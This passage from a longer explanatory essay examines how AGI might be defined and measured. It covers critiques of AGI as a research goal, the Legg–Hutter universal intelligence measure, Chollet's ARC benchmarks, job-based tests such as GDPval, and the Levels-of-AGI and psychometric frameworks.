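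The paper also rejects the reply that a better definition would solve the problem. It argues that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which the paper opposes, and that the word will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have an overarching goal, the paper proposes "the support and benefit of human beings". This goal is vaguer than any definition of AGI in common use. It gives technology a purpose, but it would not help a laboratory choose between two experiments, and OpenAI could reply that its mission already includes it.

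The recommendation to spread computing power more evenly would also be hard to carry out, because most of that power belongs to companies whose investors paid for AGI or for the products expected on the way there. Those investors might not have paid for a wider range of research instead.

### What AI researchers think

Critics of AGI as a research goal often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. Its president, Francesca Rossi, had assembled a panel of 24 researchers to assess the state of the field on 17 topics, and the society surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Of the 475 people who responded (AAAI, 2025), two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

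Two results concern AGI:

- 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.
- 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred.

This is the wording that O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote from the society's report.

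The results support weaker conclusions than people have drawn from them. Salvaggio's headline is that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, but the first question was about a method, not a date. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect a new idea to arrive next year. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a "current approach" and as AGI. For the second question, respondents chose between two compatible options. A researcher who wants to build AGI carefully would have good reason to pick the first option.

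The AGI questions may also have had far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. Respondents also seem to prefer older methods. When asked how much symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic, as in the General Problem Solver) human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half. People who hold that view would naturally doubt that scaling neural networks is enough, so their doubt isn't independent of it, though they may be right. The survey also dates from before March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

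O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had published AI papers, though only about one in twenty of those invited completed it. In answer to an open question about what one thing worried them most, about 5% named hype, half as many as named malicious use. Respondents could give only their main worry, so this does not show that the rest were content with the AGI goal.

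### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some critics want to keep a single guiding goal but replace AGI with a better one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence. The paper develops a long-standing complaint by LeCun, one of its four authors, that human intelligence is not general.

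The paper's argument starts from evolution. People are good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and recognising objects, and these abilities feel easy although they are hard to program. Chess feels hard, yet computers mastered it long ago. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human player ever, who plays badly compared with ordinary chess software. He is good only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. On this view, people call themselves general because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

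Hassabis and Musk objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Some arithmetic shows how tiny a share of all possible rules people could learn. Suppose a panel has ten switches, and a rule determines whether a lamp is on for each setting. The switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 settings, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of them have no pattern, and one could learn them only by memorising the whole table. But nobody needs to learn those rules, so being unable to is no great limitation. The case of Carlsen is also weaker than it looks, because it shows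 only that people play chess poorly compared with machines, not how wide a range of things they can learn. When most people call human intelligence general, they mean that the same person can learn chess, plumbing and law.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They argue that researchers should measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end. They expect the best route to be self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting missing parts, combined with world models, which let it simulate the results of an action before taking it. They also want researchers to try a wider variety of designs and to build specialised systems that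 work together, with different systems for tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

The paper supports specialisation partly with the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). No learning or search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. The theorem is sound, but its average includes all the patternless rules in the lamp example. The problems people care about share much of their structure, and one method may well do better on all of them. AlphaFold is better evidence, since it achieved its breakthrough by focusing only on protein structure. But DeepMind built AlphaFold while pursuing AGI as its mission, so that aim did not prevent it from building a specialised system.

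Another argument, made by LeCun, is that language models cannot manage long tasks because they produce text piece by piece and can go wrong at each step. His formula assumes that each step has a chance *e* of going wrong and that errors are independent and permanent, so the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for a hundred steps and about 0.004% for a thousand. The conclusion depends on errors being permanent, so it is weaker to the extent that a model can find and correct its own mistakes.

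As a replacement for AGI, the proposal has much of the same problem. It requires that a system be able to learn *every* human task and surpass people at it, which is broader than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling this general, but that is largely a dispute about a word. They also count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", which they don't define, so laboratories could disagree about whether a system qualifies, as they do now. Their table of failed definitions is also a little careless. They list OpenAI's definition twice, once attributed to Morris and colleagues, and reject it for a different reason each time. The valuable part of the proposal is its measure, speed of learning, which a laboratory can test soon, provided that it also reports what the system knew beforehand and how many examples it saw.

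### AGI as an ideology

Other critics focus on who wants AGI and why. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the goal to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited the ambition of perfecting humanity from twentieth-century eugenics and now present AGI as the way to a utopia. Gebru and Torres think the promise of utopia excuses present harms and concentrates power in the companies that make that promise.

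Some of the connections are real. Goertzel is a transhumanist, and Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first backers, through a conference on the "singularity", a supposed point at which technology advances beyond human control. But the account starts the history of the goal too late. Newell, Simon and Minsky wanted machines with the full range of human intelligence in the 1950s and 1960s, before most of these movements existed in their present form. Even if the goal had disreputable origins, it could still be a good one.

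Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, and a system advertised for every environment has none. This is a serious difficulty, but it already applies to chatbots, which people use for things nobody planned. Developers can test such a system for one use at a time, as a hospital might before relying on it, but they can't certify it for every use.

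Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in his October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He argued that both are flexible enough to survive failed predictions, and that followers of both feel they have seen a truth others miss. Salvaggio and Margaret Mitchell, two of the ICML paper's sixteen co-authors, used similar language in their interview with Hendrix. Salvaggio called AGI "a form of faith", and Mitchell spoke of a religious belief in it.

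The comparison fits some of the rhetoric, and it points to a real weakness, since predictions of AGI cannot fail if the people making them never define what would count as AGI. But it doesn't show whether AGI is possible. Engineers have also repeatedly postponed fusion power, with no conspiracy involved, and AI companies release products that outsiders can test and criticise. Mitchell's own experience is perhaps more telling. She once worked for a company that made assistive technology for people with particular needs, and she says that enthusiasm for AGI pushes aside the careful analysis such work requires.

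### The case for a rough aim

A goal can guide research before anyone can define it. Biologists studied heredity for decades before they knew what a gene was made of, and their findings changed the question they were asking. Likewise, AI researchers don't need to know where AGI begins if they can tell whether one system is broader than another, which they can do at least roughly by counting how many kinds of task each system does without retraining.

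On that measure, pursuing breadth has worked. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI tested it on more than two dozen sets of language tasks. It trailed specially trained systems on many of them but matched or beat those systems on some. Before then, researchers usually trained or adapted a separate model for each task. Now one model serves programmers, translators and students. Even Kriuk (2026), who argues for a rival aim in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that scaling has been a triumph in terms of task variety.

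It is less certain that the aim of AGI deserves the credit for GPT-3's success. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in 2017 as a better way to translate. OpenAI then bet heavily on making such models larger, and its belief in a general system surely made that bet easier. GPT-3 therefore owes its success partly to a narrow project and partly to a general ambition, which is a fair argument for having both.

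Defenders of AGI as a goal also say that it inspires ambitious science. Salvaggio answers that plenty of other difficult problems can inspire people. That is true, but a researcher drawn to studying intelligence won't necessarily work on climate models instead.

Dropping the term "AGI" would not stop the work either. Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman changed their vocabulary and went on building larger and more capable models. Those who want development to slow down or stop have to argue for that directly, on grounds of risk. For everyone else, the ICML paper's most useful recommendation is to be specific, which researchers can do without giving up AGI as a goal. A laboratory can aim for breadth in general and still state, for each project, what the system should be able to do and what result would count as failure.

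## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to people?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, tried to define intelligence without that comparison. They looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into an equation that applies to any system that can receive information and act on it.

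### The Legg–Hutter measure

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, so a researcher can set it any task by choosing what to reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

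The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
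- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
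- Σ means that one multiplies weight by reward for every environment in E and adds up the results. Υ (upsilon) is the total.

Kolmogorov complexity is low for anything with a simple pattern. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they could not give all of them the same weight. They also wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests do this too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment with elaborate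 rules that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

A toy case with only three environments shows what the weights do.

| Complexity K | Weight | Agent A's reward | A's reward × weight | Agent B's reward | B's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.9 | 0.0281 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
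| Total | | | about 0.228 | | about 0.154 |

Agent B does well in two environments and A in only one, but A scores higher because the simplest environment has 89% of the total weight. Even perfect rewards in the other two would raise B's score only to 0.157. The full measure has infinitely many environments, but their weights add up to at most 1, so beyond some level of complexity, all the remaining environments together hardly affect the score.

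Legg and Hutter's measure penalises narrow systems. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. They therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The highest-ranked agent is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

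People have no special place on this scale. Legg and Hutter even wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues, conversely, that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. On Earth, an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about the planet does better than one equally ready for any computable world.

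The scale also has no threshold for AGI. A forecaster would have to choose one, and the obvious choice, a typical person's score, is unknown.

### Can anyone calculate it?

Nobody can calculate K exactly, because showing that a program is the shortest one for its job would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and there is no general method for telling them apart.

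Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can check for only some of them. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. This is a good defence of the equation as a definition, but it means any measurement has to rely on an approximation.

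José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already built a test, the C-Test, in 1998. It uses Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length and is therefore computable. The questions are letter series like those in IQ tests, and the complexity of each is calculated. "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a series that runs backwards from a with one that skips every second letter. According to Legg and Hutter, the test gave sensible results with people. Their main criticism is that someone taking it only observes a pattern and never has to act.

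Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried the interactive version. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used them as environments and averaged the agents' rewards. The more sophisticated learning programs generally scored higher, as one would hope. In the same year, Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a related test to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm from the 1980s, and the two did about equally well. Hardly anyone would call Q-learning as intelligent as a person, so the result probably arose because small, random environments give people little chance to use what they are good at.

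Researchers can use these approximations as working tests to rank simple learning programs, but nobody would trust them to compare such a program with a human.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's K is defined relative to a particular "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. A task with a short description on one machine may have a long one on another.

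For many purposes the choice of reference machine makes little difference. One can always write a translator from one machine's language to the other's, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But K is an exponent in the Legg–Hutter measure, so eight extra bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 256. If a second reference machine reverses the complexities of the three environments in the toy case, to 10, 5 and 2, agent A's total falls to about 0.029 and B's rises to about 0.254. B is now far ahead, although neither the agents nor their rewards have changed.

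Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could alter the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Their example uses AIXI as defined for one machine, and an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On some other machine, this environment has such a short description that it gets nearly all the weight. On that machine's measure, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

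They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that scores on the Legg–Hutter measure, which one of them had co-invented, are entirely subjective.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a rule that excludes them. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily others can simulate them, but the calculation has no solution. A rule could allow only machines that translate easily to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Some rigged machines are also close to ordinary ones by this measure. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, a rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, even when it biases the agent by a factor of a thousand.

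A doubt about Occam's razor itself underlies the technical problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for weighting those environments. The weights then need some other justification, and the most obvious candidate is how often an agent will actually meet each environment.

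### The cost of thinking

The Legg–Hutter measure ignores how much computing an agent does between actions. An agent that needs a million years for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves but takes a second for each. Pei Wang, whose own projects look for principles of rational behaviour, instead defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

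Legg and Hutter consider limits on computing power in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If computing power is always limited in reality, the definition need not mention the limit. If some new kind of computer removed the limit, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, they would count a machine that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments.

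This is consistent, and the rat example is persuasive about what the word "intelligence" means. It is less convincing for the ways people use the idea of AGI. An employer, or a government worried about cyberattacks, needs to know what a system can do with the time and money available.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, objected instead that researchers mostly measured skill, when a developer can produce skill at any one task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before.

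If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty games and the other after twenty million, a test of skill would give them equal scores. Under Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in instructions for how to play.

Chollet also gives a formula. Very roughly, it divides how far a system had to generalise (how different the test was from what it had learned) by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, then averages the result over a chosen range of tasks. Like Legg and Hutter, he relies on the lengths of the shortest programs, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either.

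The formula would work for any range of tasks, including tasks that no person could do, but Chollet chooses the human range. He argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, so researchers should compare general AI with people, and both should start from the same knowledge. He bases this starting knowledge on "Core Knowledge", a small set of concepts that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

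### The ARC tests

Chollet published the definition together with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule is applied, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers does not help, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary statistical learning.

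The foundation that runs the tests, which Chollet co-founded, gives their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, which is not what Chollet meant by intelligence. Large language models did poorly for years, but scores rose sharply in late 2024, when OpenAI's models began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take several steps to apply. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first set and 300 seconds in the second.

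The foundation now believes that AI models have learned the test's format, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. After millions of rounds, little in the test is new to the model. The puzzles store colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its written reasoning without being told the code, which suggests it had already learned the format. This is a serious problem for Chollet's approach, because his definition requires testers to know how much experience a system brings to a task, and they can only guess at this for a model trained on much of the internet.

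ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also check that each game is new. They treat two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is less than about half as long as two separate solutions. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. Of the 135 games, 110 are not public.

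The score depends on how many actions a player takes the first time they play a game. For each level, the scorers divide a human benchmark by the system's number of actions and square the result. The benchmark is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. If it is 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

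The rule has some odd effects. A system that matches the human benchmark on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the benchmark scores only 25%. It is debatable whether the second system is less intelligent, although Chollet's definition favours the faster learner.

ARC-AGI-3 gives forecasters a stated threshold, which the Legg–Hutter measure lacks. A system beats the benchmark by matching human efficiency on games it has not seen. The best models scored below 1% when the benchmark was released and have improved enormously since. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and plans to keep making new versions as AI advances. Even the foundation would therefore not treat beating one version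 as proof of AGI.

There are other reasons to be careful with the scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the project, describes the tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they are not a fair sample of everything a mind might do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The count of actions also omits computation, so a system may compute for any length of time before each move. The foundation is right to report cost separately, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

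A model's score can also reflect human help rather than the model's own intelligence. The foundation hired researchers to write software to help a model play a few of the games. With one such program, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The official ranking at release therefore excluded software written specially for the test.

### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

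All these measures depend on someone's choice of tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that this is unavoidable. He treats "this system is an AGI" as incomplete, like "this town is to the north". To complete it, one must specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. His definition then requires, among other things, that the system succeed on a large enough share of tasks drawn at random with those probabilities.

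For any system that is better at one task than at another, a pass mark can be set between its two scores. The system then passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does. Passing therefore depends on which tasks come up, not on the system alone.

Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. His proof shows something weaker, because this is true only of a system that is already at the definition's failure limit. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on 2%. Adding 1% more of a task that it always fails raises its failure rate to about 3%, so it still qualifies. The added share has to exceed about 3% before the system loses its status.

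The main argument is correct, but it weakens the Legg–Hutter measure less than it may seem to. Legg and Hutter do specify a distribution of tasks, through the weights 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. These unequal weights are their answer to the "no free lunch" theorem, which weights every possible problem equally. Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on that theorem when they propose dropping generality as a goal. Their argument does count against the claim that the measure is neutral, but Leike and Hutter had already refuted that claim on the grounds that the choice of reference machine determines how much each task counts.

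A relative measure can still be useful. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route, so regulators set a standard driving cycle that lets buyers compare cars. No standard is needed when one system does better than another on every task in a family, because it scores higher however the tasks are weighted. The weights determine which system scores higher only when each is better at some tasks, as in the toy case. Today's AI systems have uneven abilities, so this is usually the situation when one compares them with people.

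General intelligence can be defined without mentioning people, but someone still has to choose which tasks count and justify that choice. No one has found a neutral mathematical way to do this. Those who want to know whether a machine can do a job, or whether it is dangerous, have good reason to choose tasks that matter in the human world, even if they never compare the machine's score with a person's.

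## How do definitions that compare machines with people work?

The most direct way to compare a machine with people is to test whether it can do their jobs. In 2005, Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do. He called this the "employment test" and wanted it to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it cannot tell it from a person.

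Other practical tests are narrower. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home, and AGI researchers turned his remark into a test. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's test, because it covers only one kind of skill with tools. Goertzel suggested testing whether a robot can enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than the coffee and university tests.

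### Counting jobs

In a set of lecture slides, Nilsson lists housekeeping cleaner among his sample jobs, along with receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. He therefore counted physical work, which OpenAI probably leaves out of "most economically valuable work". Whether a machine meets such a definition can depend on whether physical work is included and on how the work is counted.

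Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Ten are programmers who earn $150,000 a year, 30 are clerks who earn $40,000 and 60 are care workers who earn $30,000. A machine can do the programming and clerical jobs but not the care work.

| What one counts | Share the machine can do |
|---|---|
| Occupations | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Workers | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Wages | $2.7 million of $4.5 million, or 60% |
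| Wages for desk work only | 100% |

The machine can do "most" of the work by every count except the number of workers. The result also depends on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. A machine that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every job, but not the rest, would score 90% by tasks and zero by jobs.

Wages also change once machines take over some of the work. If the machine makes programming so cheap that employers spend only $100,000 a year on it instead of $1.5 million, the machine's share of all spending on work falls from 60% to 42%, even though its abilities haven't changed. Anyone who weights work by its price therefore has to use prices from a fixed date.

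Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, answers a few of these questions with what he calls the Economic Turing Test. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), an AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI and it does the work. Mann would say transformative AI had arrived once an agent could pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, a stricter and more concrete use of the term than usual. Unlike most company definitions, his test also specifies which people the agent is compared with, because it competes with whoever else wants the job. Fletcher and Khan point out that "human" could mean the best person at a task, a random person or an average of everyone.

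Small changes in wording also change how capable a machine must be. Sarma and colleagues adopt a definition close to OpenAI's but accept work "at or above human level", where OpenAI requires machines to outperform people. High-level machine intelligence, the related target in expert surveys, requires machines to outperform people at every task.

### Tests with real paid work

Two tests from 2025 give machines work that people do for a living. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 mostly desk-based occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the machine's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's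 Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs, followed with the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields like architecture, video production and game development. Half had taken more than 11 hours. Graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects.

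These scores are old, and models have improved considerably since. But the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, from tests published within about a month of each other, shows how much a score depends on which work is sampled. A GDPval task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A Remote Labor Index project may end in an animation or a three-dimensional model, where one corrupted file is enough to make the project useless. Both tests leave out the conversations through which people find out what a client or manager wants, so neither percentage is the share of jobs that Nilsson had in mind.

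### Levels of AGI

Six principles lie behind the grid of performance and breadth that Morris and colleagues use to rate systems:

- Judge a system by what it can do, whatever goes on inside it.
- Require both breadth and performance.
- Count mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general, but an AGI does not need it.
- Count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to use.
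- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are hard to score automatically.
- Describe a series of levels instead of a single finishing line.

From the "competent" level of the grid upwards, Morris and colleagues calculate a system's percentile only among adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare its written English with that of literate, fluent speakers. Suppose that one adult in twenty can program, and that a system writes better code than only the weakest tenth of programmers. It is at the 10th percentile of skilled adults, well below the 50th required for "competent", yet it beats 95.5% of all adults, because 95% cannot program at all. The rule also makes a competent AGI broader than any human being, because it would have to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting, and so on through most mental tasks.

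The levels are useful for comparing other definitions. Morris and colleagues place several, including Legg's and Shanahan's, at "competent". They place OpenAI's at the 99th percentile, the level now called "exceptional" and previously "virtuoso". But OpenAI's Charter mentions no percentile, and if "outperform humans" meant outperforming the typical worker, a system just above the median would qualify.

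Rating a real system involves similar guesswork. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program from 2022 that makes pictures from written descriptions, as an "expert" narrow system because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their own rule is to compare systems with skilled adults, which here presumably means illustrators, and it is far from obvious that DALL-E 2 was better than 90% of them. They withhold the next level because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible lettering. They add that it may have been only "competent" in practice, since most users could not write descriptions that brought out its best work. The "narrow" label is debatable too, because the program can draw almost anything a user can describe, which is narrow only if drawing counts as one task.

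Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks make up generality and whether any are compulsory. They define a competent AGI as one that reaches the median on "most" mental tasks, but they later expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that reached the median on 60% of tasks would meet the definition but not the later standard. They propose no test of their own but recommend one that testers can keep adding tasks to. Such a test makes a claim of AGI easier to refute than to confirm, because a critic only has to find ordinary things that the system can't do.

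Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 5, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant that people call on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that works alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose which level to use. A very capable system that only answers questions could therefore be an AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition, while OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" would seem to exclude it. Google DeepMind uses the performance levels in its safety planning.

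The expected link between performance and autonomy has held up less well. Morris and colleagues thought that full autonomy would probably come with systems at the 99th percentile or above on most tasks. Companies have since sold agents that program for hours without supervision, even though these agents do not reach that level in everything else.

### Ten abilities from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues test for the mental abilities behind jobs rather than for performance in the jobs themselves. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long lists of words, one underlying ability, short-term memory, may explain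 both. The theory has a single general factor at the top, a layer of broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI to an earlier list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition. The definition omits physical and sensory abilities such as touch, smell and bodily coordination, and it splits long-term memory, a single ability on McGrew's list, into storing new memories and retrieving old ones. Each domain is worth ten points.

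| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a long text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | planning, inferring an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | updating a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story after a delay | 0 | 0 |
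| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points within each domain depend on smaller tests. To earn the two points for common sense, for instance, a system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and above 80% on another about ordinary moral judgements, with no internet search and no partial credit. It can earn two points for science by showing proficiency in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Proficiency in chemistry means the top mark in the American Advanced Placement exam, which roughly a fifth of candidates achieve.

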